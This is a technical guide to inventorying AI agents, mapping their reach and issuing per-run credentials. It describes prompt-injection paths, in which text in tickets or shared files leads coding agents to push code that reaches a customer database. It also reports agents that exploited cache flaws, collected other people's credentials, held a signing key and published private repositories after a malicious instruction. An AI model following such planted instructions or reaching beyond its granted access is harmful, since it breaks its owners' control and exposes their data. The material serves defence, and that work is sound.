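At the invented company, each team configures its own agents, so dozens of agents carry out the 300 daily runs. The security team finds 60 agents in the admin consoles and 50 in the authentication logs. Since 40 appear in both, the team has found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different agents.

The overlap makes it possible to estimate the total. The consoles contain 40 of the 50 agents in the logs, or 80%. If they also contain 80% of all the company's agents, then 60 is 80% of the total:

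60 × 50 / 40 = 75

About five agents are therefore missing from both sources. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. With counts this small, chance alone could put the estimate off by about six agents either way, though the total cannot be lower than the 70 already seen.

The calculation assumes that an agent's presence in the logs does not affect its chance of being in the consoles. This assumption tends to fail for real agents. An agent set up by the IT department probably has its own account and a place on a managed platform, so it appears in both sources. If an employee builds an agent in an unfamiliar product, under the employee's own account, it appears in neither. Suppose the company has 20 of these employee-built agents in addition to the 75, and their runs are not among the 300 it knows about. The true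 total is 95, but the three counts are still 60, 50 and 40, so the estimate remains 75.

Matching errors have the opposite effect. If the team fails to match five agents because their names differ, the overlap falls to 35 and the estimate rises to about 86. The team should therefore check its matches before looking for missing agents.

A third source can show whether the consoles and the logs miss the same agents. If the estimate of 75 agents is right, one in 15 is missing from both. So if the app connections reveal 15 agents, about one should be new. If six are new, the estimate is too low, and the team should search for more agents like those six. Even three sources can miss an agent. In *How to Discover Shadow AI Agents in Your Enterprise*, kenhuangus describes a coding assistant that could use a live code repository from inside a sandbox where the company's security tools could not detect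 it.

The agents that appear in only one source are also worth examining. The 20 that appear only in the consoles may be dormant or running under employees' accounts. Developers may have written the ten that appear only in the logs.

### Keeping the inventory current

The team should update an agent's record whenever someone creates or retires the agent, changes its tools or credentials, or connects it to another shared resource. When a vendor releases a new product or a major update, the team should review that product's agent features. It should also track staff changes, since an agent may keep its access when its creator moves to another job. A security vendor's marketing chief warns in TechRadar's *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* that agents can keep using the access of people who have left. The checklist for departing employees should therefore include their agents.

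Some changes happen without anyone editing the agent. In an example from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, a company reviews a purchasing agent's permissions only when installing it, and other agents gradually come to rely on its output. Comparing the list with its sources regularly, perhaps monthly, gives the team a chance to notice such changes.

Signs of a stale inventory include a key in the logs that matches no record, a listed owner who has left the company, and an agent that keeps signing in after its expiry date. Sometimes the first sign is an outage. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) cites a network administrator who told 1Password, a password-software company that surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff, about a major outage that began when an agent used an expired credential. The outage took a long time to trace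 because the administrator's company had almost no records for non-human accounts.

Refusing access to unlisted agents, as the six agencies recommend, helps a company find some omissions from its list sooner, because an unlisted agent stops working and its owner complains. It may also interrupt legitimate work, so a company should first run the rule in a mode that only reports what it would have blocked. The rule does not block an agent that signs in with an employee's account, because that account is on the approved list.

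## Working out what each agent can reach

An inventory records the permissions a company has given each agent, but an agent can often affect systems on which it has no permissions. A security team can find these systems with a reach graph, a map of identities and resources in which an arrow from one to another means that the first gives access to, or influence over, the second. The team draws the graph from the inventory and the settings of each shared system, then follows the arrows outward from each agent.

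### How access spreads beyond permissions

A reach graph needs five types of arrow, and a list of permissions supplies only the one in the first row.

| Arrow | When to draw it | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | An identity may read or change a resource | The resource | Coding runs may write to the code host |
| Execution | A system runs code that a resource contains | The system, for anyone who can change the resource | The build system runs code from the code host |
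| Secret | A resource holds a working credential | Whatever the credential opens, for anyone who can read the resource | The secrets manager holds the database credential |
| Approval | An identity can approve access or change permissions | The access it can approve | A review agent decides which code the build system may run |
| Influence | An agent reads what others can write | The agent, for anyone who can write there | Coding runs read summaries in the storage bucket |

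Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that reviews of individual permissions can miss the power an agent has through approving access or influencing other agents. Parisel uses the term "gatekeeping" for cases where an agent cannot open sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it. "Composition" means that an agent's effective power depends on both its own permissions and the other agents it can influence.

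Parisel assumes that two agents that can send each other messages can also influence each other, even when one only gives tasks to the other, because the reply to a task may contain instructions.

Influence is less certain than execution because an agent may ignore a bad instruction in a file, whereas a build system runs whatever code it receives. The team should therefore mark each influence arrow as "possible". A path that depends on one of these arrows should prompt a review, but it does not prove that one agent can command another.

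### Computing reach step by step

1. Make a node for each kind of run, each shared resource and each system that acts automatically. Runs with the same permissions can share a node.
2. Work out each identity's effective permissions. Add up what it receives from its own account, its groups and its roles, subtract any denials, and apply any conditions.
3. Draw the arrows.
4. Start from one kind of run and list what it can read and what it can change. Follow every arrow that leads out of these items and add whatever is new.
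5. Repeat step 4 until a round adds nothing, then count the resources on the lists.

On the large cloud platforms, an explicit denial normally overrides a grant. The effect of a condition is harder to assess, because an agent may already meet it. For example, a rule that allows access only from the company's network does not keep out an agent that runs on that network.

A denial also applies only to the identity it names. If the invented company denied its coding account all access to the customer database, its coding runs would still have the same reach, because they would log in with the database's own credential, which does not identify the coding account.

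Step 4 has two lists because reading a resource and changing it have different consequences. A run that can read the package cache can get its packages, but only a run that can change the cache can affect other runs that use it. With a single list, support runs would appear to reach all seven resources just because they read the same cache as the other runs.

The procedure always ends. The graph has a fixed number of nodes, and every round except the last adds at least one.

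### Reach at the invented company

Report-writing runs have permissions on only two resources, so they are a good test of the method. The table assumes that the cache really is read-only.

| Round | Added to the report run's reach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Package cache and storage bucket | Its own permissions |
| 2 | Coding runs | They read the bucket |
| 3 | Code host | Coding runs can write to it |
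| 4 | Build system | It executes pushed code |
| 5 | Secrets manager | The build system can read it |
| 6 | Customer database | The secrets manager holds its credential |
| 7 | Nothing | The procedure stops |

The report run can reach six resources, but only if a coding run acts on something it reads in the bucket. A coding run can reach six without another agent's help.

The next table repeats the count under different assumptions. The last two columns show the effect of withdrawing the build system's permission to read the secrets manager.

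| Kind of run | Direct permissions | Reach, cache read-only | Reach, cache writable | After the cut, cache read-only | After the cut, cache writable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Report-writing | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Support | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 5 |

With a read-only cache, 280 of the 300 daily runs can reach the customer database. If runs can in fact write to the cache, as OpenAI's agents could, every run may influence every other, and all 300 may reach the database.

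The team can also start at the database and follow the arrows backwards. If the cache is writable, the search leads back to the company's customers. A customer writes a ticket, a support run reads it and writes something to the cache, and a coding run reads that and pushes code. The build system then runs the code with access to the secrets manager. The customer doesn't need an account on the company's internal systems for any of these steps.

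Every path to the database passes through the build system's permission to read the secrets manager, so that is the best arrow to remove. Stopping coding runs from reading the bucket would keep report runs from reaching the database, but 200 coding runs could still reach it. If builds need some of the secrets, the company can move the database credential to a separate store that the build system cannot read. With a read-only cache, coding and report runs would then reach five resources, and no path on this graph would lead to customers' data.

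### What existing tools compute

Access analysers, such as Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer, examine a cloud platform's permission settings and can report which resources outsiders can open and which permissions an account has not used. Attack-path tools connect several steps of access. BloodHound, for example, maps how an intruder with one account in a Microsoft directory could take control of others. Such maps resemble the attack graphs of earlier research. Parisel explains that explicit preconditions justify each arrow in those graphs.

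All these products depend on the settings they can read. A cloud provider's analyser doesn't normally cover another vendor's ticket desk, and permission settings alone don't show that a coding agent may follow instructions in a file. Products differ and change quickly, so a team should test any tool on paths it already knows. The invented company could check whether its tool finds the path from the code host to the customer database and the path from the storage bucket to the code host. If the tool finds only the path to the database, the team will have to add the influence arrows itself.

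### Approval, influence and least autonomy

A large company may have thousands of influence arrows, too many for people to review. Parisel proposes keeping only those that connect distant or sensitive parts of the company. The method arranges resources in a tree of divisions, departments and teams. The distance between two resources is

2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both. It is 1/2 if they have only the whole company in common, 1/8 if they share a division, and 1/32 if they share a department. Parisel multiplies this by a factor between 1 and 2 for sensitivity.

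When two agents share a resource, the graph includes an arrow if the first can write something the second can read, and the largest distance between anything the first writes and anything the second reads meets a threshold the company chooses. Parisel's worked example uses a threshold of 0.21875, which is 1/8 multiplied by a sensitivity factor of 1.75.

This rule could hide an important path at the invented company. Suppose the storage bucket and the package cache belong to the same team, three levels below the top of the tree. Report runs write only to the bucket, and coding runs read only the bucket and the cache, so the largest distance is at most 2 × 1/128, or about 0.016. With the example's threshold, the arrow from report runs to coding runs disappears, and the report runs no longer appear to reach the database. The calculation doesn't include the coding runs' permission to write to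 the code host.

A threshold of zero keeps every arrow, which is practical for a company of this size. Parisel's method compares up to n(n − 1)m² pairs of permissions for n agents with m permissions each. For the 70 agents that the invented company has found, with ten permissions each, this is up to 483,000 comparisons, which an ordinary laptop can make in seconds. The distances still help people decide which arrows to review first.

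Parisel's tests for approval are useful at any size. Suppose the invented company requires a review agent's approval before each build, and the agent reads the coding run's description of its change. The coding run then writes the text on which its own approval depends, which Parisel calls decision manipulation. The review agent would still look harmless in a list of permissions because it has none on the database.

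In authorization composition, an agent that approves another agent's access can also influence how that agent uses it. Another test checks for connected agents that together reach two areas the company wants to keep separate, such as finance and production. Parisel combines these tests with a limit on each agent's authority and a list of permitted influence arrows, and calls the resulting standard least autonomy.

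In the worked example of ten agents, two pairs fail an approval test even though all four agents stay within the individual limit, so checking agents one at a time would miss both pairs. However, Parisel invented the example, and nobody has yet measured how many false alarms the tests would raise on a real company's permissions.

Requiring human approval does not guarantee that a path is blocked either. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests were presumably legitimate, but the high approval rate is a reason to keep a path that requires approval on the graph and mark it "possible".

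### Whether any method can give a complete answer

The procedure above uses the permissions in place on a single day. Real systems also have rules for changing permissions, such as one that lets an owner share a file or an administrator create an account. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether an algorithm could decide, for any set of such rules, whether someone could eventually gain a particular right.

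Their model is a table with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. A right leaks if a command adds it to a cell that did not already contain it. A starting table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak that right.

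Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide for every system whether a chosen right can leak. They showed how to build commands that imitate any Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each subject represents one square of the tape and owns the subject for the next square. Other rights record the symbols and the machine's current state. The chosen right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can predict for every machine whether that will happen.

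A team should distrust any product that claims to prove, for all possible rules, that no permission will leak. The result does not stop the team from answering the question for its own system. Harrison and colleagues wrote that designers would have to consider restricted or individual cases, and they gave an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one operation. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found an error in one of the proofs about this restricted case. Banning the creation of new objects also makes the question decidable, but the calculation can still take too long to be practical.

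Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, showed that the 1976 proof does not cover every system in which owners decide who may use their files, although some researchers had thought it did. Their algorithm for an early and influential scheme of this kind has a running time that grows with the cube of the input's size.

They also corrected a piece of advice that matters for reach graphs. Harrison and colleagues suggested deleting trusted subjects before the analysis, since nobody expects them to pass on rights improperly. But other subjects can use a trusted subject as an intermediary. At the invented company, for example, if the team left the trusted build system off the graph, the reach of coding runs would appear to fall from six resources to three.

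The take-grant model avoids the general problem by allowing only four rules, which Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets out:

- **Take:** a subject with the "take" right over a node can acquire any right that the node holds.
- **Grant:** a subject with the "grant" right over a node can give it any right that the subject holds.
- **Create:** a subject can create a new node and hold any rights over it.
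- **Remove:** a subject can give up its own rights over a node.

With these rules, an algorithm can decide, in time proportional to the size of the graph, whether a subject could obtain a right, even though subjects can keep creating nodes. If every node is a subject, a subject can obtain the right as long as a chain of take or grant arrows links it to a subject that already holds the right. The arrows can point in either direction, because cooperating subjects can create new nodes to pass rights back.

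The build system's access to the secrets manager works like a take right, since reading a credential gives the reader whatever access the credential allows. An administrator who can assign permissions holds something like a grant right. A team whose systems fit these rules can therefore ask both what agents can reach today and what they could reach after sharing permissions and creating accounts.

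Snyder also studied theft, in which a subject obtains a right without any original holder granting it. The thief must be able to obtain a take right over a holder. Similarly, an agent that can read an account's stored credential can gain the account's access without its owner sharing anything.

Another of Snyder's results gives the smallest number of subjects that must act for a right to spread. A team can rank paths by this number. At the invented company, a coding run can on its own start a path to the customer database, while a report run needs a coding run to act on its summary, so the team should deal with the coding run's path first.

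The original take-grant model covers the transfer of rights, so an instruction in a shared file falls outside it. Later researchers extended the model to cover the flow of information. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis, used an extended version to look for weaknesses in an existing computer system and concluded that the model can be used for this.

### Permissions granted, needed and used

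To reduce an agent's reach, a team has to decide which permissions the agent can do without. The older GitHub token described earlier gives an agent far more tools than it needs to summarise one project's issues. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report in which a malicious instruction in a public project led an agent to read its user's private projects and publish them. A token limited to reading a single project would have prevented this, but the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write permission.

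Companies often estimate which permissions an account needs from the ones it has used, but this works poorly for agents. Some necessary permissions are rarely used, and agents also use permissions they do not need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 language-model agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases. An estimate based on logs of those agents' work would wrongly count the powerful tool as necessary.

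The access a task requires also depends on how the agent decides to do it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an agent preparing a report. The agent could process approved records locally, or retrieve a broader dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may require every permission it includes, even though the local plan produces an adequate report with less disclosure. Removing unused permissions after the agent has chosen the outside service would not correct that choice.

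Zhou and Zhang want agents to compare plans before asking for access. If Π is the set of plans that would do the task well enough, A(π) the permissions that plan π requires, and G the permissions already granted, the agent should look for a plan in Π for which

A(π) ⊆ G

meaning that the agent already holds every permission the plan requires. If there is no such plan, the agent can ask for a limited extension. Sometimes no plan is clearly better, for example when one needs sensitive local files and another sends data outside the company. Zhou and Zhang support the argument with an illustration and do not measure how often agents choose badly.

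A team should start the reach graph from everything an agent has been granted, because an estimate of what its task needs will be wrong whenever the agent chooses a different plan.

Parkinson and colleagues' proposal, elastic least privilege, would let an agent's permissions grow and shrink during its work. The agent starts with a small baseline and can borrow more within limits set by its owner. A separate program issues the permissions and charges a cost for each minute that the agent holds them:

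cost per minute = s × Σ(h × w)

Here w is the power of each borrowed permission, for example 1 for reading and 3 for writing. The factor h rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The factor s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out. It is 1.5 when the session has one of those three properties and 3 when it has two. The program refuses any request that would add the third.

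The agent can see how much of its budget each permission uses, and it can return a permission early. In a simulated build fix, it borrows permission to read the code for six minutes and then adds permission to write for another six, using 93 units in total. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. In a simulated attack, the budget limits a misled agent to eight private projects, and a ban on certain combinations of permissions blocks its attempts to publish their contents.

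Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the design and have not tested whether real agents would respond to the costs. The program can also count only the permissions it has issued. Like a reach graph, it would miss both credentials built into tools and programs with wide permissions that an agent can trick into acting on its behalf.

### Missing arrows and when to recompute

The main weakness of a reach graph is that it omits access gained through unknown vulnerabilities. OpenAI's settings in April 2026 would have shown that runs could install packages from the cache, but not the software flaws that agents later exploited there. A small reach on the graph is therefore weak evidence of safety if the agent uses complex software that many others share.

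The team can partly allow for this by adding imaginary arrows. For each shared service, it can assume that every run with any access can also change the contents, and then count again. At the invented company, the count stays the same for the storage bucket, the code host and the ticket desk, but with the package cache, support runs can reach seven resources instead of two. The cache therefore deserves the closest monitoring, even if a test shows that it is read-only today. The recount leaves out anything else an attacker could reach from the cache's server, such as the internet.

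Parisel recommends repeating the analysis whenever permissions, resources or approval steps change. A team should also repeat it when someone discloses a vulnerability in a shared service or a tool behaves differently. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool may begin sending data to an outside service while its name and inputs stay the same. Since the calculation takes little compute, software can run it every night and report any new path to a sensitive resource.

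The team should also run it before approving a change, because a new permission for one agent can extend the reach of another. Suppose the invented company lets support runs read the storage bucket so that they can quote from reports. With a read-only cache, support runs can now reach three resources instead of two. Report runs can reach seven instead of six, because they can now write text that support runs read and may act on at the ticket desk. Someone who checked only the support agent's record would see one more read-only permission and miss the change to report runs.

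## Monitoring credentials

The package cache's log records all 300 of the invented company's daily runs under one name. If a strange file appears in the cache at 14:05, the security team has to find out which run left it before stopping that run or checking what else it did.

Other records can narrow the search. If runs last 30 minutes on average and start at an even rate over a ten-hour day, about 300 × 30 / 600 = 15 are active at any moment, so the time of the entry cuts the candidates from 300 to about 15. If the company also records which container had which network address, the address in the log may identify the run. This temporary measure takes little work, but it fails when requests pass through an intermediate server, because they all arrive from that server's address.

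### Four ways to give runs their credentials

The table compares four arrangements by the log entry each would produce for the strange file. The company has found 70 agents, so each agent averages about four runs a day.

| Arrangement | What the log shows | Who could have done it | Setup | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared key | "cache-reader" | Any of 300 runs that day | A few minutes | A thief gets the access of every run, and replacing the key interrupts them all |
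| An employee's access | "maria.lopez" | Maria, or any run that uses her login | One click or a copied key | The agent can reach everything Maria can, and its actions look like hers |
| One identity per agent | "payments-coding" | About four runs that day | An account for each of 70 agents | The credential keeps working between runs |
| One short-lived token per run | "payments-coding, run 0817, for maria.lopez" | One run | A service that issues tokens, and changes to each resource that must accept them | Whoever controls the issuing service can create a token in any name |

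Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026) that agents should not borrow an employee's login. He would give every agent its own identity, then ask whether it is doing a job for the business or a task for one person. An agent that sorts support tickets works for the business, so it acts under its own identity and can change only the tickets' labels and routing. An agent that changes servers usually works for one engineer, so each request should also carry the engineer's identity. The agent can then do only what both are allowed to do, and the log shows both identities.

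Some services accept only a fixed key. For these, Thakker recommends an intermediate server, or proxy, that adds the key to the agent's requests. Claude Code uses such a proxy for GitHub. But if all agents share one key behind the proxy, they look identical in the service's log, so the proxy needs its own log that records the run identifier of every request.

*Rethinking infrastructure access in the age of agentic AI*, a post by the software company HashiCorp about its own products, demonstrates separate accounts for each session. An agent investigates a broken web server under an account whose name combines the operator's user name, the agent's name and the time. It then queries a database under a second account and repairs the server under a third. The software removes each account after its session. Investigators can see from any of these names who started the work. But the three names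 differ, so connecting the sessions reliably would require a run identifier that appears in all three.

### Issuing a token for one run

A per-run token is a small signed file that states who may do what, and until when. The company could issue one in six steps:

1. The scheduler, the program that starts runs, creates a run identifier and records the agent, the task and the person who asked for the work. The agent takes no part in this step, so it cannot choose its own name.
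2. The new container asks a token service for access. The service checks facts that the host machine supplies about the container, such as which program it is running, so the container does not need a stored password.
3. The token service works out the run's permissions.
4. It signs a token for one resource and records that it has done so.
5. The resource checks the signature, the expiry time and the permissions. It then carries out the request and logs the run identifier.
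6. When the run ends, the token service revokes the run's tokens and refuses to issue more.

If A is the set of permissions the agent may have, H the set the person has, and T the set the task needs, step 3 should grant

A ∩ H ∩ T

which contains only the permissions that appear in all three sets. Suppose the coding agent may write to every project on the code host, while Maria may write to the payments project and read the customer database. If her task is to fix a test in the payments project, the token allows writing to that project and nothing else.

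| Field in the token | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Token number | 7f31 | Lets a log refer to the token without containing it |
| Agent | payments-coding | Connects the request with the inventory |
| Run | 0817 | Separates this run from the agent's other runs |
| Task | Fix failing test, ticket 5521 | Helps responders judge whether a request was normal |
| Delegating person | Maria Lopez | Shows whose authority the run is using |
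| Resource | Code host | Makes the token useless elsewhere |
| Permissions | Write to the payments project | Limits what the run can do |
| Issued and expires | 14:00 and 15:00 | Limits how long a stolen copy works |
| Linked key | Fingerprint of a key in the container | Prevents use of the token without that key |

Some runs have no delegating person. If a failed test starts a run automatically, the token's field for the delegating person should record that trigger, and responders can find the agent's owner in the inventory. Entering the owner's name in the field would make it look as though the owner had requested the run.

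Each token works at one resource, so coding runs need three tokens and the other runs need two. The company would issue 200 × 3 + 80 × 2 + 20 × 2 = 800 tokens a day. Software can easily issue that many, but people could not check each one, so the company has to get the rules for step 3 right in advance.

### Passing narrower authority to a sub-agent

Suppose that Maria's coding run creates a sub-agent to compare three packages. The sub-agent needs to read the package cache for a few minutes and has no reason to write to the code host. The run sends its cache token to the token service and asks for a narrower one. The service checks that

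permissions of the sub-agent ⊆ permissions of its parent

and that the new token expires no later than the parent's. It then issues a token that names Maria, the coding run and the sub-agent in order. If the sub-agent creates another agent, the service applies the same two checks and adds a fourth name.

The Cloud Security Alliance describes a form of delegation in which each step carries a signed record of who authorised whom, when and for what, so a resource can verify the whole chain without contacting a central register. Forwarding the parent agent's token to the sub-agent would be easier, but the log would record the sub-agent's actions as the parent's. Thakker also points out that a forwarded token can be stolen from any server that receives it.

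A chain of names records how authority passed from one agent to another, but not where an agent got its information. If the sub-agent reads a malicious package description and recommends that package, the coding run may install it with its own valid token. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) therefore separate a graph of delegation from a graph of where information came from in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources from 2023 to 2026. They argue that a system should consult both graphs each time an agent calls a tool.

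Surapani and colleagues set three requirements for any consequential action. Investigators should be able to trace it to a person, it should stay within what that person delegated, and the person should be able to contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three from end to end. They identify two main unsolved problems: enforcing rules while the agent works, and limiting the combined effect of many separately permitted actions. Per-run tokens help with tracing but do little to limit that combined effect.

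### Standards and NIST's agent identity project

A company can use existing standards instead of inventing its own token format. The standards below come from the February 2026 paper by Booth and colleagues and from *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by NIST, the US standards institute.

| Standard | What it does | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE, with its software SPIRE | Gives a running program a cryptographic identity after checking what it is | Step 2 |
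| OAuth 2.0 | Issues and delivers access tokens | Steps 3 and 4 |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Lets a program ask for detailed permissions instead of broad ones | Step 3 |
| Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) | Ties a token to a key, so that a copied token alone does not work | Linked key |
| Transaction Tokens | Carry the limits on a request through a chain of services | Sub-agents |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes accounts across systems | One identity per agent |

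OAuth and SPIFFE are widely used, but Transaction Tokens are still under development. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, uses OAuth to authorise access, so a company that already uses OAuth for its employees can build on that.

NIST's project on agent identity has not yet produced a guide that companies could follow. Its February paper drew more than 600 responses. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* that some respondents wanted new standards, but more preferred to extend existing ones.

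*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles give each agent its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST accepts that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

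NCCoE invites comments on a rolling basis through the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.) NIST plans laboratory demonstrations and then a practice guide with example designs. A company that needs per-run tokens this year will have to choose its own combination of standards.

### Events to record

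A log of successful requests shows only part of a credential's history. The token service, the scheduler and the resources should together record nine events.

| Event | What to compare it with | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | The scheduler's list of active runs | A token for a run that does not exist |
| First use | The time of issue | A token that somebody saved for later |
| Use from a new place | The container that received the token | A stolen copy |
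| Use by two runs | The run named in the token | One run passing its access to another |
| Refresh | The expected length of the task | A run that is keeping its access alive |
| Change of rights | An approved request | An agent widening its own permissions |
| New account | An approved request | A second way in that survives revocation |
| Use after the run has ended | The scheduler's end time | A copy that outlived its run |
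| Revocation | Later requests with the same token | A resource that still accepts it |

Several of these checks fail when runs share a key. Runs routinely use a shared key at the same time, and because the key isn't tied to one run, its use after a run ends isn't suspicious. With per-run tokens, simultaneous use and use after the run ends are both useful warnings because neither should happen in normal work.

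Each container may get a new network address, so checking for token use from "a new place" against a list of familiar addresses would raise an alert for almost every run. The company should instead compare the address each request comes from with the address of the container that received the token.

Logs should identify a token by its number or fingerprint and never contain the token itself. NIST's post lists logs among the places where people leave working credentials unprotected. The company also has to keep its records of issuing tokens long after the tokens expire. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga, cites a case in which OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach. If a company had deleted both an account and the record of who used it by then, it could not trace the name in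 an old log to a user.

In the same article, Mitiga criticises guidance on AI incidents that NIST and two other US agencies published in October 2026. Mitiga says the guidance recommends monitoring the model, the harness, the host machine and the network, but omits identities and tokens. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but its objection is reasonable, because the system that receives a credential logs each use, and an agent normally cannot edit that log.

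### Credentials that nobody gave the agent

Agents can also find credentials that the company did not issue, as OpenAI's agents did when they collected 14 working Hugging Face credentials in July 2026. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may look for orphaned credentials, which still work although nobody is responsible for them.

An agent can come across a secret during ordinary work. In HashiCorp's demonstration, the agent prints a web server's settings file to find out why the server has stopped. The file contains only a wrong port number and a short message, but many programs keep passwords in such files. A password in this file would have entered the agent's working memory and possibly the session recording.

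Software can search the shared storage bucket, code host, package cache, tickets and saved agent notes for text that looks like a credential. One method looks for known formats, since many companies start their keys with a fixed prefix. Another looks for long strings of random characters, which catches more secrets but also flags harmless file identifiers. A third compares the text with fingerprints of the company's own secrets, which causes very few false alarms but cannot detect anybody else's credentials. All three methods can miss secrets that an agent has compressed or encoded, so a scanner should also unpack and decode common formats.

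If all outgoing traffic from an agent's run passes through a proxy, the proxy can compare each credential with those the company issued to that run. A credential that belongs to another run suggests sharing or theft. One that the company didn't issue to any run probably came from outside. The check is simpler if the proxy adds every credential itself, because the agent's own requests should then contain none.

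The proxy can only check traffic it can read, so the company has to decrypt its agents' connections at the proxy. The proxy may also miss a password that an agent types into a web form. Even so, the check suits cases like the one in May 2026, when OpenAI's agents used other people's Hugging Face tokens through a centrally controlled web cache.

Agents can also obtain credentials by asking users for them. The Model Context Protocol lets an agent request more information from its user during a task, and NIST notes that the agent could use this to request a password. The protocol's documentation warns against doing so. The proxy cannot distinguish a password that an employee types into a chat from any other credential that nobody issued to the run.

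**Telling the owner.** When a scan or a proxy finds a credential, the team should:

1. Restrict access to the file or message, and keep a copy as evidence.
2. List the runs that read it, if the storage logs show this.
3. Identify the organisation that issued the credential, without logging in to test whether it works.
4. Tell that organisation where the credential was, how long it was there and which requests used it.
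5. Ask the owner to revoke it, and search for other copies.

Any run that read a file containing a credential may have copied the credential, so deleting the file is not enough to secure it. Testing somebody else's credential would repeat the agent's unauthorised access, and the organisation that issued the credential can check it more safely.

### How long a stolen credential works

A credential that expires after a time L can fall into a thief's hands at any point between 0 and L. If every moment is equally likely, the average time left is

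(1/L) × ∫₀ᴸ (L − t) dt = L/2

where t is the credential's age at the theft. A one-hour token therefore works for another 30 minutes on average, and a 90-day key for another 45 days, which is 2,160 times as long.

The averages hide two problems. An agent that copies a token as soon as it arrives gets nearly the full hour, so the company should plan for L as well as L/2. Irregular replacement also makes matters worse. Suppose that staff mean to replace a key every 90 days but in fact alternate between 30 and 150 days. The average lifetime is still 90 days, but a random theft is more likely to fall in a long period than in a short one. The average time left is then

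(30² + 150²) / (2 × (30 + 150)) = 65 days

and a replacement schedule that looks right on average leaves a thief 20 more days than a regular one.

Short-lived credentials also make the company less dependent on a fast response. A one-hour token stolen before OpenAI's identity alert of 19 July would have expired hours before the company began to stop the runs. However, expiry does not protect against a thief who holds a signing key, as the agents in that incident did.

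Refresh tokens also weaken the benefit of short-lived access tokens. A program uses a refresh token to get new access tokens without logging in again. Thakker warns that a refresh token stored beside an access token is itself a long-lived secret. If it lasts for 90 days, the average window for misuse is again 45 days, even though each access token lasts only an hour.

A token can also remain valid after its run ends. If tokens last one hour and runs take 30 minutes, each of the company's 800 daily tokens stays valid for about 30 minutes after its run. During the ten-hour day, about 800 × 30 / 600 = 40 tokens from finished runs would be valid at any moment. The company can revoke each token when its run ends, or issue shorter-lived tokens and renew them while the run is active.

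### Why revocation may not work at once

Revoking a credential means canceling it before it expires. Suppose a token expires at 15:00 and the team revokes it at 14:20. Whether the token stops working before 15:00 depends on how each resource checks it.

A resource that checks only the signature and the expiry time will keep accepting the token for 40 minutes, because it doesn't check with the token service for changes. Designs that let resources verify tokens without contacting a central register, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's, have this drawback. Other resources query the token service but save the response to reduce traffic. If they save it for five minutes, the token may work until 14:25.

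A connection can stay open after the password or token used to open it stops working. Many databases check a password only when a program connects, so an agent may stay connected after the password changes. HashiCorp's software lets administrators end live sessions for this reason. Someone who stole a token may also have used it to create an account or a second key, which would still work after the token is revoked. The team should therefore close open sessions and search the log for accounts and keys created with the token.

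In September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that they cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. A company still has to measure how long its own systems keep accepting a revoked token. A tester can revoke a token, repeat a harmless request to each resource every ten seconds and note when each one refuses it. The test should include a connection opened before the revocation. After revoking a stolen token, responders must assume that the thief still has access for the longest delay measured.

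### Letting software choose the permissions

In step 3 of the issuing process, somebody must decide which permissions a task needs. People cannot do this for 300 runs a day, so *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested whether software could do it from the task's description.

The system grants a permission only if three checks agree. A role ceiling limits the permissions each department may have. A classifier, a model trained to sort text, reads the task and predicts which permissions the task needs. Fixed rules then remove forbidden combinations, such as permission to both read a database and send web requests.

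Noyan trained a small language model as a classifier on 500 invented tasks and tested it on another 100. The tasks were set at an imaginary company with six departments and 15 possible permissions. Each permission counted for one, two or three points depending on its risk, so an agent with all 15 had 31 points of exposure.

| Checks in use | Share of the 31 points removed | Tasks that lost a permission they needed |
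|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | 27.9% | Not reported for the test tasks |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
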